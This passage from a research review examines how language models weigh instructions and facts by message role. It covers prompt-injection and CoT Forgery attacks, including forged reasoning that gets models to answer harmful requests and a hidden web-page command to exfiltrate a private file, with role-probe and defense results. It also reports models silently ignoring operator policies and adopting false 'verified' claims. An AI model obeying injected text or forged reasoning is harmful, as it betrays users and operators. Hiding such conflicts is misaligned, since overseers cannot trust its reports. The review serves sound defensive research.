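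The formatting tasks also come closest to isolating the effect of role, because the wording and position in the message list stay the same and no task tools interfere. In them, the developer role improved gpt-oss's adherence to the policy by 11 to 14 points. The gap was larger across all task types when the policy came last, with adherence at about 88% for a developer message and 54–63% for the same text in a user message. So the role itself has an effect on gpt-oss, usually in the intended direction. On the Qwen models, the real system role lowered the policy's success by 5 to 38 points, averaged over all the tasks.

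This is awkward for developers of agents, since rules about tools are often the ones they most need the model to follow. The shop might tell its assistant to call an approval tool before the refund tool, which resembles the tasks in which the system message did worst.

Models can follow an operator's policy less often when it is part of a longer prompt. Laddha and colleagues embedded each instruction from 50 of the tool and file scenarios in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The gpt-oss models then followed the operator's policy 15 to 30 points less often than when it stood alone. On Qwen, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

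### Conflicts among several instructions

An agent may receive three or more incompatible instructions at once. A developer who had tested every pair might hope to predict the result from a standard assumption called Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Each instruction i then has a fixed strength v, and

P(model follows i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

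where the sum covers all the competing instructions. For example, if the user's line beats the tool result three times out of four, and the tool result and the memory note are evenly matched, the strengths are 3, 1 and 1. With all three present, the user's line should win 60% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the pairs and used them to forecast conflicts among three and five instructions. Forecasts based only on the order of the instructions improved in every configuration when the task's position was also included. On Qwen 3, the later of two instructions won 17 to 29 points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may read an instruction after the task as a correction to it.

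Giving each source its own strength improved forecasts of which source would win for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. On most Qwen 3 configurations, knowing who supplied an instruction therefore added little once the order was known. Chance mattered for every model, so one successful trial is weak evidence that a prompt works. Even a forecaster who knew how often each source had won with the same sources in the same order would have named the winner in only 44–70% of replies.

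### Priorities written in the prompt

A developer could also write the ranking into the input as ordinary text. In one experiment, each instruction had a number from 1 to 6, and a rule in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) stated that lower numbers take precedence. Extended reasoning helped the larger Qwen models considerably. For example, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it.

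Again, the models score higher when only decided replies are counted. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but in 87% of all usable ones. Even with only two priority levels, no configuration kept them in order in at least 95% of usable replies. Another benchmark, ManyIH, used up to twelve levels, and according to Laddha and colleagues, more reasoning also improved accuracy on it for some models.

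Wording can influence a model without any numbered rule. *Control Illusion*, a study by Geng and colleagues that Laddha and colleagues cite, examined conflicts between system and user instructions in six models. Phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message changed the models' choices more than the system role did. This is worrying for retrieved text because whoever writes a document controls its wording, even if the harness controls its role.

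Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it will rarely tell the user that there was a conflict. In every configuration of the main experiment, at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the disagreement or hedged. That figure comes from searching for fixed phrases, so it may miss unusual wordings, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. For example, a shop manager who is told that the assistant has paid a refund would normally have no sign that it had disregarded a rule requiring approval.

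### Why another benchmark gives system prompts a better score

The experiment by Laddha and colleagues has limits. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios, and most of the instructions are a single line of English. Each source has only one label wording, so the results don't show how much a different wording would change them. Companies that host closed models may add their own system text, which outsiders cannot see or hold constant. The figures for Qwen and gpt-oss are therefore not reliable estimates for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

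*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on a different set of conflicts, with more encouraging results. On average, models followed the system prompt's requirements in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, and the user's requirements in 69.6% of conflicts with a tool result. But overall scores varied widely, from 32.9% to 97.8%.

The kind of conflict probably explains part of the difference. In *IH-Benchmark*, the system prompt often contains an explicit restriction, such as a forbidden word, and the user asks the model to break it. Laddha and colleagues' policies name a choice, such as one style of field name, without ruling out a change, so a model can interpret a later message that names another style as an update. If this is right, a shop would do better to write "never pay a refund above $500 without approval, whatever later messages state" than "refunds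 above $500 need approval". *IH-Benchmark* tested a version of this by adding stricter wording to the system prompt, which helped some models but not all.

The benchmark's results on tools are consistent with Laddha and colleagues' findings. Of the requirements a system prompt could impose on a user, models were worst at respecting restrictions on which tools they may call.

When tool results conflicted with what users wanted, several models resisted injected instructions to take unauthorized actions better than instructions to change the language or factual content of a reply. At a shop, for example, a model might ignore a hidden instruction to issue a refund but follow one to misstate the refund policy. A customer service agent who relied on that answer could then approve the refund.

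The 15-point gap between the two averages shows that tool results are a harder case for current models. But McCauley and colleagues used different requirements in the two sets of conflicts, and the sources also differed in position and wording. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more weight the system role carries than the user role, or what would happen if a developer moved one passage from a tool result to the system prompt.

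### Information about people

All of these experiments are about instructions, but most retrieved text is information. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) moved the same information about people between the system prompt and the user prompt, and treated the system prompt as a possible source of bias. The same question applies to saved memory, because a harness may store a customer's age or nationality and place it in the system prompt of every later conversation, where the customer normally cannot see it.

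A difference in the answers would be a good reason to check where a product puts personal details, but it would not show that the message role caused the difference, because the text's position changes too. Which of two instructions a model follows also doesn't show which of two factual claims it will accept, because that depends on other features of the text.

### What this means for retrieved text in the system prompt

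A developer may reasonably expect that an instruction will often carry more force in a privileged role on a model trained like gpt-oss. This is a reason to keep retrieved text out of that role, since an instruction in a web page or an old customer remark may gain the same force as the developer's own rules. As He and colleagues argue, the harness has to label text correctly because models learn to give privileged text more influence. The risk may be smaller on Qwen models that give little weight to the system role, but on those models the role also does little to protect the shop's policy.

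Keeping the refund policy in the system prompt and the retrieved passages in later messages doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the policy. If a later passage contained a competing instruction, the Qwen models would be more likely to follow the passage. Among replies that clearly followed one or the other, gpt-oss would usually follow the policy, but it would probably follow a rule about which tool to call less reliably than a rule about formatting.

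Some retrieved text will end up in the system prompt anyway, because several harnesses put saved memory there. In that case, the experiments support placing the developer's rules before the retrieved text in the same message. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, putting the retrieved text in quotation marks would remove its authority, but Laddha and colleagues did not test whether models follow that rule in practice.

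None of this evidence shows that a *fact* becomes more useful or more credible in the system prompt. The model may even find it harder to locate there, at the start of a long session. To find out, a developer would have to test the same passage in both places, in both orders where the format allows it, with the real tool definitions present and several replies to each question. A limit that must always hold, such as manager approval for refunds above $500, is safer in the refund tool's code, which can reject the payment whatever the model has read.

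## How does a model work out whose words it is reading?

When a model follows a tool result over its operator's policy, it may have mistaken the tool result for the user's words, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. Tests that pit instructions against each other can't distinguish these explanations, because they record only what the model did. Several groups have therefore examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads.

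Research has found that role markers leave a trace inside many models, but that writing style, position and plain claims about the text's source can outweigh it. In gpt-oss-20b, the same command succeeds far more often when the model internally represents it as user text. Some models also carry out an attack despite an internal signal that they have read one, so misperception doesn't explain every failure.

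### How a role probe works

Every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from these activations without changing the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built role probes, which estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text.

Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for a probe, because role and style are correlated in them. User messages tend to look like questions, and a model's reasoning looks like deliberation. A probe could score well by recognizing questions, without learning anything about role markers.

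Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages from large text collections, none of them conversations, and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply, and tool. Each passage has the same words in all five versions, so only the markers distinguish them. Some chat templates put the reply after a section of reasoning, which pushes it later in the input, so they added filler to the other versions to keep the positions equal. They trained the probe only on the activations of the passage, not those of the markers.

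At each layer, the probe converts an activation h into a probability for each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

Training sets the weights w and b, and the sum covers all the roles. Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it could identify roles both in unseen neutral text and in real conversations, a kind of text it was not trained on.

### When style and role marker disagree

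They first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers in place, and 83% with every marker removed. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the average was again 85%, and the probe assigned the same text only a 2% probability of being a user's.

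They then placed each of 200 real conversations inside a tool result, as if an agent had fetched it from a web page. The table gives the average probabilities, in percent, for the parts that users wrote.

| Model | Registers as user text, in a user message | Registers as user text, in a tool result | Registers as tool text, in a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
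| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The markers had some effect, lowering the probability of user text by 3 to 12 points in each model, but style had a much larger one. If the markers alone determined the result, the middle column would be close to zero. The models' own replies were even harder to disguise, and inside a tool result they still registered as replies with a probability of 85–98%. These figures come from the middle layers, but the same pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

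Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for when a model reads text that imitates a role as coming from that role, and gives it that role's authority. For example, a model could mistake an email to the shop for the customer's request because it is phrased like one, even though the harness correctly delivered it as a tool result.

### From confusion to obedience

A model gives its own reasoning unusual weight because it is supposed to act on the conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether outsiders can exploit this with an attack they call CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", the usual term for a model's written reasoning. The attack adds text in the style of the model's reasoning to a user message or a tool result. Across six OpenAI models from 2025, it succeeded on about 60% of a set of 313 harmful requests. The same requests succeeded 0–4% of the time when sent alone or with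 standard attacks. Forged reasoning succeeded 60% of the time with an absurd justification and 63% with a plausible one, so the models seem unlikely to have been assessing the justification as they would a stranger's argument.

In the more informative rewording control, another language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average probability that the probe assigned to the forgeries being reasoning also fell, from 79% for the originals to 29% for the reworded versions. The originals scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. When the researchers grouped all 626 attempts by this probability, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

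That rise may mostly reflect the difference between the two versions. Rewriting a passage changes many things at once, and in forum replies Ye, posting as charlescye, acknowledged that the measure was ineffective at predicting which forgeries of the same style succeeded.

The test of ordinary prompt injection is better controlled, because the malicious command never changed. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to send out a private file. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 short frames to place around the command. Some stated plainly who was speaking, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some were irrelevant text. The probe measured only the command's tokens.

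Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% that registered most strongly as user text. A plain claim about who is speaking can therefore change how the model internally represents the words that follow.

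charlescye argues that the model's confusion about roles causes its obedience. The command is the same every time, and the measurement comes before the reply, so whether the model obeys can't have influenced the measurement. On this argument, anything else that changes with the claimed role and also drives obedience would have to be role identity or a part of it.

The argument assumes that the frames affect success only by changing the role the model assigns to the text. The paper's regression gives some reason to doubt this. With the claimed role held constant, a 10-point rise in the probe's probability that the text was user text multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But with the probe's probability held constant, claiming that the text came from the user still raised success, and claiming that it came from a tool lowered it. The probe may be an imperfect measure of role, or the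 frames may also have another effect, such as making the command look more urgent. The experiment is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection on gpt-oss-20b, but part of the rise from 2% to 70% may have other causes.

### Why later text registers less as system text

System messages normally come first, so position is another clue to role. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and fed the result to gpt-oss-20b. The earliest tokens registered as system text with a probability near 100%, whatever they were, and the probability then fell almost steadily. When they inserted the model's real system prompt, correctly marked, 100 tokens into the text, it registered as system text with a probability of only about 5%. Even in its usual place, a system prompt registered less strongly as system text the longer it went on.

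This fits the drop that Laddha and colleagues saw in gpt-oss when the operator's policy was part of a longer prompt. The probe can also partly predict such failures. In 160 conflicts between a system message and a user message, the balance between the two readings predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

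Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the probe. When the policy came last, the gpt-oss models followed it far more often as a developer message than as a user message. The role marker clearly mattered late in the input, where the probe suggests that a system marker barely registers. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the probe had no category for developer messages. But the difference is a reason not to conclude from a low probe reading that the marker has no effect on what the model does.

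### What a role probe can miss

The probe's probabilities must add up to 100%, so it can't indicate both that a passage sounds like a user and that it came from a tool. A reading of 88% user and 9% tool therefore doesn't prove that the model's activations no longer encode the tool marker. Style may push the activations strongly along the directions the probe uses, while another direction still encodes the marker. Checking this would require a probe trained on every combination of style and marker, but these probes were trained only on neutral text.

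There is good evidence that role markers affect a model's activations even when style gives no clue to the writer, and that some models can use this information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same neutral description in an assistant, user or system message and changed nothing else. In 13 of 25 open models, including both gpt-oss models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also correctly say who had written the message, while none of the other 12 could.

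The researchers then edited the mark and found that these models use it. At each layer, they took the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and gave the assistant message the values from the user version. In all seven setups they tested, the model then claimed the message as its own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message, although in the weakest case it closed only 9% of the gap.

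This result is compatible with role confusion, because a marker may be enough to identify neutral text but be overridden by a style that strongly suggests another role. Li and colleagues also compared only assistant, user and system messages, so their study doesn't show whether models distinguish user text from tool results, the boundary that matters most for prompt injection.

A role probe is also a poor tool for changing what a model does. According to charlescye, the directions it finds are effects of the model's internal sense of role and don't control it. Early attempts to change behavior by editing activations along these directions looked promising but were not robust.

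### A readable signal in a model that follows the user

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal in direct conflicts between system and user. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. They gave each of eight models one requirement in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, and checked the replies with code. All eight models followed a requirement at least 94% of the time when it was given on its own.

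To estimate what the system role adds, the researchers subtracted a baseline:

authority effect = share of replies that follow the system message − share that follow the first of the same two instructions in a single user message

The eight models fell into three groups.

| Group | Authority effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Respects the hierarchy | Gemma-4-31B +45, gpt-oss-20b +20, Gemma-4-E4B +19 |
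| Little effect | Gemma-3-27B +2, Gemma-4-E2B −3 |
| Follows the system message less than the baseline | Qwen2.5-7B −15, Llama-3.3-70B −26, Llama-3.1-8B −29 |

Gemma-3-27B is a useful check because its chat template has no system role and joins the system text to the user's message, so one would expect an effect near zero. The negative scores are more doubtful because the baseline puts both instructions in one message, and Laddha and colleagues found that splitting two instructions into separate messages greatly reduces the advantage of the first. A model that ignored roles could therefore score below zero. For the same reason, the positive scores may understate how much the system role helps.

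Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it generated any text, predicted which requirement the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%). A classifier given only the pair of requirements, their wording style and which one was in the system message reached 80%. The 17-point gap came from information in the activations that these features don't capture. The probe reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, with gaps of 20 and 16 points.

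The probe learned to predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere. A model that treated both instructions as user text would still have to pick one, and a probe could read that choice too. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B encodes the system message's priority even when it follows the user. The signal also seems to be specific to the kind of requirement. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on one category were right only 50% and 56% of the time on average when tested on another.

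Steering offers better evidence that the model is able to follow the system message. The researchers averaged probe directions from four of the conflicts and added the result to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 12. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The method failed in two of the eight versions of these conflicts, and the researchers tried it on no other model. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes brought the share to only 15.6%, which suggests that a direction that predicts a choice very well may have little influence over it.

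### Registering an attack and obeying it

Prompt injection gives a more direct test of whether a model can perceive an instruction without obeying it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and office email. The final test used tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

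In eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the signal that an injection is present reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 at the best layers. These models cover a much wider range of sizes than the four that Ye and colleagues probed, which had roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also ran their position test and their 1,000 injection attempts on only the smallest of the four. But a signal that an injection is present doesn't show what role the model assigns to it, so the results from the eight models don't show that role confusion occurs at every size.

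The scores also overstate how well the probes detect injections. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) reached 0.91–0.98 without any access to the model, using seven numbers that describe position in the conversation and text length. They also trained probes on six open models with the recipe from Dong and colleagues and compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. In applications included in the probes' training, the median score fell to 0.87, and the probes raised false alarms at 80% of the harmless points.

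Adding matched harmless examples to the training data and using a simpler classifier raised the score against harmless moments to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones. So the activations do contain information about the injection itself, but a badly designed probe can get most of its score from something else. Role probes avoid this problem because every passage appears in every role.

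Dong and colleagues describe a "knowledge–action gap" between this signal and what the agents do. In their hardest settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. They examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected an injection. In some failures, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the risk, while in others it identified the risk and the model went ahead anyway.

They also inserted a question at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and read the probabilities of the two possible answers. The model's agreement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond predicted injections with an AUROC of 0.947. That statement correctly attributes the directive to the tool output. The question might have prompted the model to look for a directive, but the information needed to identify one was available to it.

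When the probe raised an alarm, adding a short passage of reasoning about injections cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B to 2.9%. On gpt-oss-20b, where Ye and colleagues have their best evidence of role confusion, it cut the rate from 44.0% to 7.0%. If confusion had completely erased the model's information about where the text came from, this reminder should not have helped so much. Ye and colleagues could reply that the reminder helped the model recognize a familiar kind of attack without improving its sense of who was speaking. They suspect that most current defenses work this way and will fail against unfamiliar attacks.

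In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to link probe readings of a command's role to the model's actions. In their prompts, a user either asks the model to carry out a command or asks it to summarize a note containing the same command. Probes distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

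The researchers then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and, in one request, replaced only the part of the activation that lay along the role direction d:

h′ = h + d dᵀ(h_other − h)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, this edit never changed the tool choice at layers 8 to 16, but it changed 82–98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. The choice is therefore sensitive to this direction only late in the model. The paired requests differed in the tool they needed, not in role, so the test doesn't prove that the model normally uses role to choose a tool.

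Editing along the same role direction did little against real injections in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, leaving the attack success rate near its starting level of 34.6%. Editing along a direction taken from runs where attacks had succeeded or failed lowered the rate to 21.2%. Such directions also transferred poorly between kinds of sources. One that Yu and colleagues fitted to poisoned memory cut the success rate of those attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% but had little effect on attacks through tool results. A defense tuned on web pages may therefore need separate work before it protects saved notes.

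Neither explanation accounts for all of this. Misperception better explains why the same command succeeds or fails depending on its framing. The agents that wrote down the risk and then took it fit the other explanation, that a model can recognize whose words it is reading and fail to act accordingly. Both could happen in one reply if a model recognizes that a tool result contains a command but still processes the command's words much as it would a user's.

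### Marking every token as instruction or data

An ordinary model has to carry information from the role markers to every token between them. Each token begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same whether the token is in an instruction or a document. Some researchers have changed the embedding so that it also marks the token's role.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (x, y) in it into (−y, x). This adds no parameters and keeps the relations among data tokens intact. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with special tokens around the instructions and data and a prompt explaining which was which.

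The separation test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not the second. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness in most models. The next table shows the average success rate of indirect prompt injection, in percent.

| Test | Special tokens and prompt | Rotated data embeddings |
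|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45 | 36 |

An earlier design, ISE, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data tokens, barely changed these averages. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that ISE helped little because its role signal fades as it passes through the model. Both designs let a probe separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but ISE's advantage over the ordinary model had mostly disappeared by the later layers.

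Zverev and colleagues also gave the injected words in a rotated model their ordinary, unrotated embeddings. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. Only the role signal changed, while the wording, style and position stayed the same, so the experiment gives stronger evidence than the probes that such a signal can affect obedience. However, it tested a signal that the researchers built in, not the one that ordinary models learn from their markers.

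Rotation has not solved the problem. More than a quarter of the StruQ attacks still succeeded, and the tests covered only single exchanges with small models. *ASIDE* doesn't report whether text that imitates a user or the model's reasoning can still override the rotation. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in a shared space without enforced separation. The proof doesn't rule out a large reduction in successful attacks.

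The harness must also identify which tokens are data before it can mark them. That is easy for a customer's email, which the shop can always treat as data. It is harder for a saved note where the model has combined a manager's rule with a customer's claim, because neither mark fits the whole note.

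## What makes a model believe retrieved material?

A model can refuse every order in a tool result and still act on a false fact in it, as in the false refund policy example. Kumar and Chopra (2026) therefore argue in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that researchers should measure deference to sources as a separate kind of agent failure, alongside failures to follow the instruction hierarchy.

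Researchers usually count a model as believing a claim if it gives the claim as its answer, whether it is convinced or just doing what the task seems to ask. By this measure, most models believe retrieved text easily, often even when they would have answered correctly without it. Anyone can add the word "verified" to a claim or repeat it, and both make the claim more persuasive. It is much less clear that the tool role itself makes a claim more persuasive.

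### Does a tool result persuade more than plain text?

A memory store can make an agent's guess look like a fact it looked up. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives the example of an agent that infers from a half-finished thread that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves this as a note. Four days later, the store returns the note as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, although nobody has checked it.

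Bronder tested part of this problem on Claude Opus 5. Each conversation named an invented item and asked for its code, which could be AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE. The model could also answer ABSTAIN. Bronder planted a code in one message and kept the correct code out of the conversation. The table shows how often the model gave a planted code that was wrong.

| Study | No code for the item | Earlier assistant statement | Tool result | Tool result marked "unchecked" | Plain-text record |
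|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 | not tested |
| 2 | not tested | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | not tested | not tested |
| 3 | not tested | not tested | 57 of 60 | not tested | 60 of 60 |

In the first study, the opening message was an instruction to retrieve a particular record, followed by a tool result and then a statement by the assistant. The model often adopted a wrong code from the tool result but never from the assistant's statement. A preference for recent text can't explain this, because the assistant's statement came later.

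Bronder fixed the prediction and statistical test for the second study in advance, and the gap appeared again. If the two formats were equally persuasive, a gap that large in that direction would occur about once in 200 tries. But the rate for tool results had halved in four days under the same model name and settings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The third study compared the tool result with a stronger plain-text alternative. The opening message announced two records with the same fields and told the model to inspect both. One arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text in the same message. The model now adopted the wrong code from the plain text every time and from the tool result almost every time.

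The model in the first two studies may therefore have used the tool result simply because the task called for it. Those studies had seemed to show that a tool result carries more authority than ordinary text, but the user had asked for the record in the tool result and not for the assistant's statement. When the user asked for both records, plain text did at least as well.

The third study doesn't prove that the two formats are equal, because both rates were so close to 100% that neither format could show an advantage, and because Anthropic's message format requires the tool result to come before the text. Bronder also never tested an assistant statement that the user had asked for, so the results don't show that the model discounts assistant statements in general.

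### Why the "unchecked" wrapper did not help

One condition in the first study put the record in a wrapper with ten extra fields, including a support status of "unchecked" and a notice that retrieval is not verification. The model still adopted a wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. In the 12 trials where the planted code was correct, the model gave that code 3 times, compared with 11 without the wrapper.

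Nothing in the conversation distinguished correct records from wrong ones, so the wrapper can't have made the model reject correct records in particular, even though the results look that way. Across all 36 trials, the model used the record 25 times without the wrapper and 18 times with it, and abstained in the rest. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

At best, then, the wrapper made the model a little more cautious about every record. It labeled both right and wrong records "unchecked", so it didn't help the model tell them apart. Even the plain record had a field giving its basis as "INFERRED". The model also had to reply with a single word, so it couldn't give the code and add that nobody had checked it.

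These studies cover one model and one artificial task, with a few dozen trials in most conditions. The model had no information suggesting the planted code was false, so answering with it may have been a sensible response. Researchers need questions that a model already answers correctly to test whether retrieved material makes it abandon those answers.

### When the text contradicts what the model knows

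In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) put 542 factual questions to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first without a tool and then with a tool result that the researchers had made correct or incorrect. Because they knew whether the model's answer or the tool's was right, they could distinguish reasonable trust in the tool from blind trust. The table gives percentages for the four instruction-tuned models and for one run of a larger model.

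| Model's own answer | Tool result | Outcome | Four 7–9B models | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Model kept its right answer | 6.5–17.1 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Model switched to the tool's answer | 86.0–93.1 | 96 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0 | 85 |

The models followed the tool only slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In two of four model families, a probe found the correct answer ranked highly in the activations even as the model repeated the wrong one. Two annotators read 120 replies that had followed a wrong tool result, and none mentioned a disagreement.

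The tool format mattered for two of the five models that Varlamov and colleagues tested. When the same value arrived as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong value 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. Llama also followed correct values 12 points less often, so it relied less on the supplied value whether it was right or wrong. The other three models showed no clear difference. Some models may therefore be more likely to accept a value from a tool result, although Bronder found no such advantage over announced text with Claude Opus 5.

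Newer and larger models are better at resisting false documents, but they still adopt wrong answers from them. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer unaided, along with a document supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the document's answer more than half the time on every dataset except one, which used claims that openly contradicted common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

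Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Documents on psychology misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings, so models seem less likely to resist or flag a falsehood when it is plausible. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer, so a user who sees only the answer would miss some of these warnings.

Some of this deference occurs because models treat following the document as part of the task, even when they could disregard it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed a contradicting document 94–98% of the time in a single exchange. They had answered only 46–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had no correct answer of their own to give instead. But when the prompt told Gemini to use its own knowledge, it followed the document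 only 11.8% of the time.

Models can also fail by departing from a source they were told to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models tasks that required them to stay faithful to a supplied source. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces on opposing sources, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. A model that resists false documents is therefore not necessarily better, because it may also replace a shop's real policy with its own view.

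Agents that search repeatedly can do worse with wrong search results than with none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions and tools fixed and changed only what its searches returned. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with real results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 when every search returned the wrong paragraphs. A single bad result did much less damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with real results and 39.1 when an early search returned misleading results but later ones worked.

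### "According to the verified source"

Kumar and Chopra added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, where X was a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of previously correct answers switched to X.

Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, switching only 0.6% of the time. This is surprising because Gemini readily followed documents in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. The tests differ in wording and format, and a model that resists one kind of cue evidently won't always resist another.

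The wording of the note mattered more than its presence. Gemma-4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time when the note was hedged, 21% when it was assertive, and 66% when it mentioned a verified source, even in a weak form. A model can similarly make a hesitant remark sound certain when consolidating it into a memory entry.

A user's claim of expertise was usually less persuasive than a verified source. Compared with no note, a note from a self-described domain expert lowered GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 3 points, while the same note from the verified source raised it by 35. Companies have trained models not to agree with users too readily, but this training may not carry over to sources.

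Kumar and Chopra have evidence from inside the models that the two tendencies are partly separate. They took the average difference in activations between prompts with a wrong source note and prompts without one, and used it as a source direction v. They then removed that direction from the activation h:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing this direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points. Removing a direction built from user notes reduced it by at most 11 points. The two directions are nearly parallel, so they may mostly capture that somebody has endorsed an answer. A second edit, with its settings fixed in advance, shifted the activations of the words naming the speaker from "source" toward "user". It closed 55–61% of the gap in persuasiveness between sources and users without changing the text.

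They also moved the verified-source claim to other places in the input. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on a separate set of test questions, so its figures aren't comparable with the switching rates above.

| Model | Inserted note | System message | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 89.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
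| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.7 | 42.9 | 64.0 |

All four models accepted the false claim least often when it was in a system message or a retrieved document. Two gave more wrong answers with the system message than with the document, and the other two did the reverse, so these results give no sign that the system role makes a false claim more credible in general. However, the claim's position changed along with its format, and the two OLMo models answered fewer than 100 questions each.

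### Named sources and repetition

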